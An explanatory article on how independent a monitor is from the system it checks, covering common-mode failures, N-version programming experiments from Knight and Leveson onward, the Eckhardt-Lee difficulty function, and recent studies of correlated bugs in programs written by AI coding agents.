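# Independence Between a System and the Monitor That Judges Its Reliability

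## What does it mean for a monitor to be independent of what it monitors?

A monitor is any mechanism that judges whether people can rely on another system's output. It may be a circuit, a few lines of code inside a program, a second program, a machine-learning model or a person. A spreadsheet row that tests whether the columns add up is a simple monitor. Flight control computers contain far more elaborate ones, and companies that use AI models often have another model grade the answers. Monitors are useful on the rare occasions when the system is wrong, so a monitor that tends to go wrong on the same occasions is much less useful than its record on ordinary days suggests. Independence is the property that should prevent these shared failures, though engineers use the word for several different things.

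Faults shared by every copy of a part became a bigger concern as hardware improved. Designers in the 1960s mostly worried about parts breaking, and one solution was to install copies. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) describes how the Apollo guidance and control system used threefold redundancy and a vote to pick the correct output. Copies work well against wear, because two parts seldom break at the same moment, but they don't protect against a mistake that every copy contains. In Hitt and Mulcare's view, common-mode failures had by 2001 replaced physical hardware faults as the major threat to safety-critical aircraft electronics. In a common-mode failure, several redundant parts fail at nearly the same time, generally from a single cause.

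### The vocabulary

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in everyday English. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the usual definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is a flaw that can cause an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is a departure from correct service. Suppose an insurance program should give a discount to customers aged 65 and over, but a programmer writes "over 65". The mistake in the code is the fault. It lies dormant until a customer aged exactly 65 applies and the program puts them in the wrong age group, which is an error. If the program then quotes the wrong price, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before using it.

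Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a program does what its specification (the written description of what it should do) requires but the specification is wrong. If the error had been in the insurer's rule book instead of the code, the program would have followed the rules and the customer would still have paid too much. A monitor that compares the program with the rule book would not detect the error.

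Aviation regulators use these terms in a different order. *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, by the Certification Management Team of the authorities of Brazil (ANAC), Europe (EASA), the United States (FAA) and Canada (TCCA), uses "error" for the developer's mistake and "fault" for its first local effect.

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can give a false alarm by warning when the output is right, or it can leave a failure undetected by giving no warning when the output is wrong. Coverage is the share of the system's failures that the monitor detects. Avižienis and colleagues define it relative to a class of faults or errors, so a figure such as 99% means little unless the reader knows which faults or errors the measurement included.

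High coverage alone is easy to get, since a monitor that warns every time catches every failure. High accuracy is also easy if failures are rare. If a system fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to respond), a monitor that never warns is right 99.9% of the time. When failures are this rare, even a monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of good outputs gives about ten false alarms for each correct one, and its users may learn to ignore it.

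A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts due to one shared cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of large aircraft, includes in its definition of a "single failure" any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent. If one cause could disable both a function and its monitor, the loss of both therefore counts as a single failure. Designers must assume that a single failure will happen, however improbable it is, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic.

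### One calculation

The chance that a failure gets past the monitor is

P(undetected failure) = P(system fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the system fails)

This equation holds for every system and monitor because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Independence concerns the second factor, the miss rate. If a system fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses 1 failure in 100, then 1 demand in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100) ends in an undetected failure.

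Now suppose that 60% of the system's failures come from a cause that also prevents the monitor from detecting them. The monitor misses all of those, and it misses 1 in 100 of the remaining 40%. Its miss rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604, and about 6 demands in 10,000 end in an undetected failure. That is about 60 times as many as before, although the system fails no more often and the monitor still catches 99% of the other failures.

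Much smaller overlaps also increase the number of undetected failures. If only 1% of the failures come from a shared cause, the miss rate nearly doubles, from 1% to almost 2%. Once the overlap is large, improving the rest of the monitor helps very little. In the 60% case, a monitor that caught every one of the other failures would reduce the rate of undetected failures only from 6.04 to 6.00 in 10,000.

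The figure of 1 in 100 might come from a test in which engineers plant failures and count how many the monitor catches. If none of the planted failures come from the shared cause, the test will give 1 in 100 even though the monitor will miss 60 in 100 in service. Reliability researchers know a similar mistake from systems with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, call it well known that the two channels' failures can't be assumed to be independent. The probability that both fail is then not simply the product of their separate failure probabilities.

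Dependence can also help. A monitor that targets the system's known weak spots may miss fewer of its failures than a statistically independent monitor would, so independence is not the best possible result. Assuming independence is convenient, but it does harm when it is too optimistic about how well the monitor catches failures.

In practice, the 60% is the number that is hard to find. The ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team wants aircraft makers to describe in words which mistakes each safeguard covers and which it doesn't, and it rules out numerical probabilities for development mistakes. The calculation is more useful for seeing how much harm sharing can do than for certifying a particular aircraft.

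### Four meanings of "independent"

The National Academies called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of independent checks on software. It is misunderstood partly because the word has at least four meanings, and a check can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

The calculation uses the statistical meaning of independence. Two parts fail independently if learning that one has failed on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it. This describes how the parts behave in use. The other meanings concern arrangements people make beforehand, often in the hope that statistical independence will follow.

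One way to seek independence is separate development, in which different people build the system and the monitor without working together, perhaps using different tools. *Software Fault Tolerance*, a NASA tutorial (Torres-Pomales, 2000), states the underlying assumption: "software built differently should fail differently". John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 that found more shared failures than this assumption allows.

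Designers can also give the system and its monitor separate physical resources, such as processors, power supplies and cables, so that one fire or one broken wire cannot stop both. Two boxes at opposite ends of an aircraft can still contain the same development mistake, and the Certification Management Team leaves physical independence out of its treatment of such mistakes.

Separate management and funding keep the developers from overruling the checkers or cutting their budget. IEEE (2005), the engineering association, in its standard for software verification and validation, defines independence by three requirements:

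- Technical independence calls for people who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test and how, and reports its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence puts the budget outside the developers' control.

IEEE describes five common arrangements, which meet these requirements to different degrees. In the "modified" form, the main contractor does some or all of the development and also selects the checkers. The checkers have their own staff and money but report to a company with a stake in the software. In the "integrated" form, the checkers have separate managers and funds, but they work side by side with the developers and review unfinished work, so they may lose some of their fresh view. In the "internal" form, the checkers come from the developer's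 own organisation, which weakens all three kinds of independence. IEEE warns that these checkers may miss a mistake because they use the same assumptions that hid it from the developers. IEEE (2025) is a newer edition of the standard.

Some definitions combine these meanings. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, the software company Ansys' copy of terms from a road-vehicle safety standard, has a single entry for "independence" that covers both the absence of dependent failures and the organisational separation of the parties.

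A monitor can be independent in several senses and still share a fault with the system it checks. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to check the interest on its savings accounts. The firm has its own managers and a fixed fee. Its programmers write the checking program from scratch and run it on their own computers in another city. The check is therefore separate in management, development and hardware. But the bank's program and the checking program both follow the bank's description of how to calculate interest, which leaves out leap years. On 29 February both programs make the same error, so their results agree and the checking program passes every account.

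Whether two parts are independent depends on the cause of failure. Two light bulbs from one box have the same design and maker, yet they usually burn out at unrelated times. Avižienis and colleagues allow channels of identical design as protection against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They call for separate designs to protect against lasting design mistakes.

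### How sharing defeats a check

The bank's check failed because of a shared document. A monitor and the system it monitors can also share input data, a design or, if they learn, training examples.

An oven's thermostat and its overheating alarm can fail together if both take their input from one sensor. If the sensor reads 50 degrees too low, the thermostat keeps the oven heating and the alarm never sounds, even though both respond correctly to the reading they receive. Better logic in the alarm would not help, but a second sensor of a different kind probably would.

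The Certification Management Team's worked example includes a similar case. In its invented flap control system, a command lane drives the flaps and a monitor lane checks the command lane. Both lanes use the same type of position sensor on the pilot's flap lever, so a design mistake in that type of sensor could move the flaps when nobody had asked for it. The example lists the protection against this as "None", on the grounds that such sensors are simple enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

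A system and its monitor can share a mistake if both are built from the same specification. If a recipe misprints a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon, two cooks who follow it will make equally salty soups, and comparing the soups will not reveal the error. The more faithfully the cooks follow the recipe, the more alike the soups will be. The four aviation authorities reach the same conclusion about software. Different source code and different compilers (the tools that translate source code into machine instructions) protect against several kinds of mistake, but not against a mistake in the requirements. Writing the same requirement as both text and a diagram does not help either. The authorities prefer an alternative function with a different and simpler job, which might also use fewer sensors.

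If a system and its monitor share a design, the monitor can miss an error even when the specification is right. For example, if a design mistake in a pocket calculator's chip makes it get a sum wrong, another calculator of the same model will give the same wrong answer. Hitt and Mulcare cite a real design error of this kind in the arithmetic unit of a microprocessor that was widely used at the time.

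In systems that learn from examples, training data largely takes the place of a written specification. Suppose an email service has a spam filter and a backup filter that checks whatever the first lets through. Both were trained on the same messages, which people had sorted by hand, and the sorters had put a certain kind of fake invoice among the genuine mail. Both filters will tend to pass such invoices, even if different companies built them using different methods. The backup filter may also classify the invoices as genuine with a high confidence score, because its training examples consistently labelled such messages that way.

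Shared data can be harder to detect than other kinds of sharing. An engineer can trace a wire back to a common sensor or look up a requirement that two programs share. But a few mislabelled messages are hard to spot among millions, and two companies that collected their data separately may still have used the same public sources.

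## Do programs written separately fail separately?

N-version programming is meant to protect software against design mistakes by having it written more than once. Several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. A computer then runs all the versions on each input, and a voter selects the answer that most of them give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

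With only two versions there is no majority, but a disagreement still shows that something is wrong, so each program monitors the other. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed.

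Supporters hoped that the failure probabilities would multiply. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. A vote among three versions goes wrong when at least two fail, which would happen on about three inputs in a million. Some supporters therefore argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

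Before 1986 nobody had properly tested whether programs written separately fail separately. In two earlier experiments, researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions of the program agreed on it, so they could not detect mistakes that both versions shared.

### The 1986 experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine designed their experiment only to test statistical independence. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for part of an imaginary anti-missile system, all working from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 radar points, tests fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed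 by an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email.

After the students finished their own testing, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. They recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results for an input differed from the 28th program's. Because each input represented an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that one million inputs were equivalent to about twenty years of service.

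The programs were reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, about 1% of them.

To find how many coincident failures to expect, take each program's measured failure rate, p1 to p27. If the failures are independent, then

P(no program fails) = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p27)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one fails)

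With the measured rates, this comes to about 127 of the million inputs, and the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the same figure. In the test, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 failed together on two inputs. The total was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

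All the common faults in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one university does not explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. Other pairs overlapped much less. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on an input where a Virginia program also failed.

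A monitor that checks one program against another depends on how often the second is wrong when the first is. Averaged over all pairs, the published counts put this rate at about 1.8%, compared with 0.05% if the programs failed independently. Comparing two typical programs would therefore have caught at least 98% of one program's failures. That is good coverage by most standards, but it could miss 35 times as many failures as the multiplication rule predicts.

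Knight and Leveson describe two of the shared faults. Some conditions require comparing angles, and in one fault, four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, but cosines barely change near 0 and 180 degrees (those of 0 and 1 degree differ by less than 0.0002), so a comparison of limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

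The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, when the other two points lie in the same direction, or 180 degrees, when they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, one of these programs failed on 231 inputs and another on only 37, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

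Both faults came from a gap in the programmers' mathematics, and the researchers thought neither came from the specification. Many of the faults that only one program had were ordinary slips, such as typing y[i] for y[j]. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered two possible reasons for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, an idea that other researchers have since formalized as the "difficulty function". Alternatively, testing may remove the individual slips but leave the common misunderstandings.

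They rejected independence only for this problem and said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They added that N-version programming might still work if designers allowed for coincident failures when predicting its reliability.

### What the critics said

Avižienis, at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph disputed the result for years. Nearly five years after first publishing it, Knight and Leveson quoted their critics passage by passage and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

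The main complaint was that the students had not done real N-version programming. Avižienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests only screened programs for entry to the experiment, and that the students had done their own testing first. The programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000 tests, a lower rate than any published for the UCLA experiments. The critics' own programmers were also students. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's program failed together with one by a Virginia student who had none.

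Avižienis and Lyu also thought the problem too small to allow much diversity. Their own experiment with Honeywell used a 64-page specification, while the one for the launch problem was six pages. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer one was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to vote on programs, because the outputs must be comparable, and each extra value compared is one more that every version must calculate in the same way.

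The critics' best evidence came from the UCLA experiment. Before accepting its six programs, the team had removed 82 faults, and only one pair was identical. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that a count of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA team had not published the figures needed to determine how often its programs failed together.

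Joseph's subtler objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as lost whenever a majority of versions failed, even if the versions gave different wrong answers. They replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed, and that a second count, with a separate vote on each result, had come out the same. Their reply is sound for a voter that has to keep an aircraft flying, but Joseph's point has more force for a monitor, because two different wrong answers still set off the alarm, which was enough on the A310.

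An experiment could check the claim that a better process would remove the shared failures, and NASA had already funded a suitable one. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers at four universities had developed and certified. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors and must keep working when some of them fail. Knight and Leveson say that the development method was close to UCLA's and that Kelly was a member of the group. The group again rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently.

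The specification caused much of the trouble in an experiment with twenty programs. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces more than 200 questions that the programmers asked about it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* lists 61 distinct faults found in testing. Fewer than 12% of them showed any correlation, but those appeared in as many as 14 programs. Most of the correlated faults were trivial and easy to catch by testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

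### How much diversity still helps

Voting can be worth having even if failures are not independent. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated the benefit from the 1986 data. An average program failed about 700 times in a million, and an average trio under majority voting failed about 37 times. Few other techniques achieve this 19-fold improvement, although it is much smaller than the roughly 640-fold improvement that independent failures would have given.

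In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on the state of the sensors. Cai, Lyu and Vouk repeated the experiment in Hong Kong for *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, using 34 teams of four undergraduates and a corrected specification. The results were much more favourable. After an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, 30 of the 34 programs never failed on another 100,000 inputs. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, all involving one badly written program whose team had hard-coded some results to suit particular test cases.

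Cai and colleagues put the benefit of a three-version system at 900 to 20,000 times, which is too high because they counted each coincident failure as if it affected only one of the 5,984 possible trios. Each pair of programs belongs to 32 trios, so the average trio failed about 0.3 times in 100,000 inputs and the average program 139 times, an improvement of about 450-fold. Cai and colleagues also did not point out that the 57 coincident failures they observed would have passed Knight and Leveson's test, since about 62 would be expected if the four programs failed independently at their measured rates. This is what one would expect if ambiguity had caused much of the overlap at NASA, but four failing programs are too few to show that a clear specification restores independence.

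A buyer must choose between paying for three programs that vote and spending the same money on perfecting one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions are more reliable than one excellent version, and cheaper in the long run. He judged that even the best methods of the time would improve a single program less than voting does, and he expected the advantage of voting to grow as the versions became more reliable.

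Littlewood and two colleagues at City University in London tested that last step in a paper with the same title as Hatton's. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs from the 1986 set one at a time. The benefit of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose to 59-fold after ten and 92-fold after fifteen, which broadly fits Hatton's view. The NASA data mostly showed the opposite trend. In the conditions where the programs were most reliable, the benefit of voting was only 2- to 5-fold. The researchers acknowledged that neither experiment was designed for this question, and concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend a given project will follow.

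In 2001, Lui Sha assumed a fixed budget and reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, summarises his argument that spending all of a limited supply of time and money on one version is almost always better than dividing it among three. Hatton and Sha disagree mainly about how quickly extra effort improves a single program. The university experiments don't show who is right, because almost none compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money.

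The budget matters less if the versions already exist. In *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) studied four database servers, which store and look up records for other software: Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, PostgreSQL and Interbase. For each of 181 reported bugs, they took the commands that trigger it in one product and ran them on the others that offered the same function. Only 12 bugs made two products fail, and none made three fail. In four of the 12 cases, both products gave the same wrong result with no error message, so comparing the results would not have revealed the failure. For every pair of products, comparison would have revealed at least 95% of the failures.

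Between 44% and 66% of the failures, depending on the product, gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Standard backup arrangements for databases would miss these failures because they rely on a faulty server crashing or reporting an error. A second product would have exposed nearly all of them. Gashi and colleagues then collected 92 bugs from later releases and got much the same result.

These products overlap far less than the student programs do, perhaps because each company designed its own internals without a common document to follow. But bug reports show only how many faults two products share, not how often users run into each one. If customers meet one of the four undetectable bugs every day and every other bug once a year, the real coverage is much worse than 95%. Gashi and colleagues say that failure logs would have been better evidence, but that none were available.

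### Programs written by AI

Language models have changed the cost side of this argument, since they can write another version of a small program for very little money. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that can write, run and correct code. Five agent products, running 23 models between them, made 69 attempts, one per model in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave a wrong answer.

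On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence between the programs, because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about 85 of the expected 115. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, while the observed number hardly changes.

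| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the programs | Students | AI coding agents |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per voting trio | about 37 | 131 |

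All counts in the table are per million inputs. The agents' programs were more reliable than the students' individually but less reliable in groups of three. Voting improved the reliability of the agents' programs 3-fold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs in 1986. The agents' programs would also have made poorer monitors of one another, because when one was wrong, a second chosen at random was also wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% for the students' programs.

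Nearly all of this overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake reports that the points don't fit when they do.

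The same mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust, and in the work of different agents, but none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance test failed on any input. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. For the circle error, that seems to excuse the agents too much, because the requirement is difficult but clear. Their explanation better fits a rarer fault, where the specification left open which of two equivalent angles to compare, and two programs built on a Gemini model chose differently from the reference program. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but disagree at limited precision, much as the students' cosines did forty years earlier.

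The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible trios. Of these, 11,844 (68%) never failed, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst trios still failed 419 times. According to the published totals, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and most of the 18 failed on no others. Any trio with at least two of these programs got all 419 wrong, because those programs formed a majority. These 5,406 trios accounted for nearly all the remaining failures.

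Voting was very good at removing failures that only one program had. The program with 10,469 failures produced more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and two correct programs would outvote it every time. Voting did almost nothing against the circle mistake. On those 419 inputs, a random program had a 37.5% chance of failing, and a random trio had a 31% chance. If more than half of the programs had made the mistake, voting would have made these failures more common. Comparing two programs that both made the mistake would not have raised an alarm either, because the question has a yes-or-no answer and their wrong answers would match.

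The experiment used a single specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language, so another problem might have produced a smaller or larger cluster. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. Roughly two thirds of these further tests were edge cases, such as the largest input the rules allow.

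They measured the fraction of the possible gain that voting delivers. Suppose that an average program solves 80% of the problems completely, and that voting would raise this to 90% if failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 84%, it has delivered 0.4 of the possible gain. In their data the fraction was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so adding two more programs hardly helped. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

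The choice of model made the most difference. Groups of three programs from one model achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain, and groups of five only 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a program most needs checking, than on ordinary inputs.

No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, had a reliability of 0.98 alone, and the best mixed pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. This supports Sha more than Hatton, though for a different reason. The extra versions cost almost nothing, but most came from weaker models, whose votes could override a correct answer. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and several of the twelve they did test were old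 by 2026. The agents in the other study ran newer models, and their programs still failed together.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which asks whether values on a grid connect, most of the 34 faulty programs made the same mistake of working from totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Even so, the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns and looked quite diverse.

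## Why do separate efforts go wrong in the same places?

Two students who take the same exam in different cities may both get question 12 wrong and most of the others right, without any copying, because that question is hard for both of them. Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model in a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their data. The model shows that programmers who have no contact will still write programs that fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts.

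### The difficulty function

The model starts from an imaginary population of all the programs that people might write from one specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on x. If 3 in 100 of these programs mishandle 29 February, that date has a difficulty of 0.03. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the "intensity function", and later researchers renamed it the difficulty function.

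A randomly chosen program, run on an input that arises in normal use, fails with probability E[θ], where E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

Now choose two programs, A and B, independently. On one particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). The choice of A has no effect on the choice of B, so both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all inputs gives

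P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. The multiplication rule predicts (E[θ])², and the excess is Var(θ), which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separate development therefore leads to independent failures only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unreasonable to expect in most applications.

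Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.0001. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

One program fails about 11 times in 10,000, and two fail together about once in 10,000, which is about 83 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

This is because a failure of A is evidence that the input is hard. Only 1% of inputs are hard, but they cause 91% of A's failures, and B has a 10% chance of failing on each of them. Someone who used B to check A would therefore find that B fails on about 9% of the inputs where A fails, compared with 0.11% of all inputs.

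Adding more programs helps less than the multiplication rule suggests. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical example where a typical program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs, and no input has more than a 10% chance of making a randomly chosen program fail. A designer would need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion by majority vote, rather than the five that would be enough if the programs failed independently.

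### Inputs that expose errors

An input can be "hard" in this sense because it reveals mistakes that other inputs hide, even if it is easy to think about. For example, a car's door warning light should turn on if any door is open. If a program misreads the sensor on one door, the mistake shows only when all the other doors are shut, because any other open door would turn the light on anyway.

Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes this effect in a follow-up to PODS, an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a nuclear reactor protection program. The researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs with nothing obvious in common exceeded the rate expected from independent faults to almost the same degree. Their outputs depended on an OR operation, which gives "true" if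 any of several conditions is true, so an error in one condition stayed hidden unless all the others were false.

The difficulty function also explains the number. Suppose an OR operation exposes errors on a fraction P₀ of inputs, and a program has a probability e of containing an error that shows on those inputs. Then one program fails with probability E[θ] = P₀e, and two fail together with probability E[θ²] = P₀e². The multiplication rule gives P₀²e² for two programs, so they fail together 1/P₀ times as often as it predicts, whatever the value of e. If P₀ is 1%, they fail together 100 times as often.

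The 1986 experiment may not fully generalise, because its launch problem contains many OR operations and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for this kind of masking. But the NASA programs, which had little scope for masking, also failed together. In one case, two different faults in the code that detects broken sensors both tended to cause failures just when a sensor's status changed.

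### Using two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. A team that works with different tools, training or algorithms may be more likely to write some programs and less likely to write others, so Feldt (1998) describes a method in their model as a set of probabilities over all the possible programs. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for methods A and B

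P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method still has trouble with 1% of inputs, but a different 1% for each method. Each program still fails about 11 times in 10,000, but both fail together only about twice in 10 million, a sixth of the rate under independence. If the methods share even a tenth of their hard inputs, though, the two programs fail together about 8 times as often as independent programs would.

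The formula implies that two programs built by different methods can't fail together more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs. They can, however, fail together more often than two programs built by the better method, so a manager who gives one team poor tools for the sake of variety may make the system less reliable.

### Letting diversity happen or forcing it

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish two ways to run such a project. Managers can leave the teams free and hope that natural variation between people will produce different mistakes, or they can force diversity by imposing different languages, tools or algorithms. The Eckhardt and Lee formula describes the free teams, whose failures can at best be independent on average, whereas forced diversity can make the covariance between failures negative.

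A manager cannot tell from the theory which differences to impose. Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a series of decisions and show that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour, but a difference between two programs helps only if it changes which inputs are hard. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little relation to the number of shared faults. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tried various imposed differences and combinations of them on a large population of programs. Some combinations did much better than uncontrolled diversity, but the gains varied so much between decisions and between problems that the researchers found no simple rule, not even "the more diversity the better".

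Separate programs can also have faults that never cause failures on the same input. This happened without planning for some pairs of faults in PODS. One program's fault could only produce a 1 when the right answer was 0, and the other's could only produce a 0 when the right answer was 1.

Designers can also vary the inputs instead of the programs. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the 1986 programs fail, changed them slightly and ran the same programs again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The method works well if the inputs that cause failures are isolated and badly if they form large blocks. Tandem computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, and the second copy kept running after 82% of the software failures.

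### A test with thousands of programs

A few dozen programs are too few to draw a difficulty function. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used 36,123 programs written for a single problem. They came from a University of Valladolid website where anyone can submit solutions for automatic marking. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), includes this study and gives the details.

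The problem's rule halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until reaching 1. Starting from 22, this gives a sequence of 16 numbers. A program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that starts from any number between them. Van der Meulen and Revilla ran the programs on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50. To study pairs of programs, they used only each author's first attempt. Of these 13,575 programs, 5,518 were right on every input.

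The most common mistake was to assume that the smaller number always comes first, which the specification did not say. About a third of the first attempts made this mistake and failed when the larger number came first. The difficulty function is therefore high and roughly flat across nearly half of the inputs.

The researchers then removed the worst programs in steps, to imitate better and better populations, and calculated the benefit of a second program at each step. They measured this benefit as the failure rate of a single program divided by the rate at which two programs fail together. If failures were independent, pairing two programs that each fail one time in 1,000 would give a 1,000-fold benefit.

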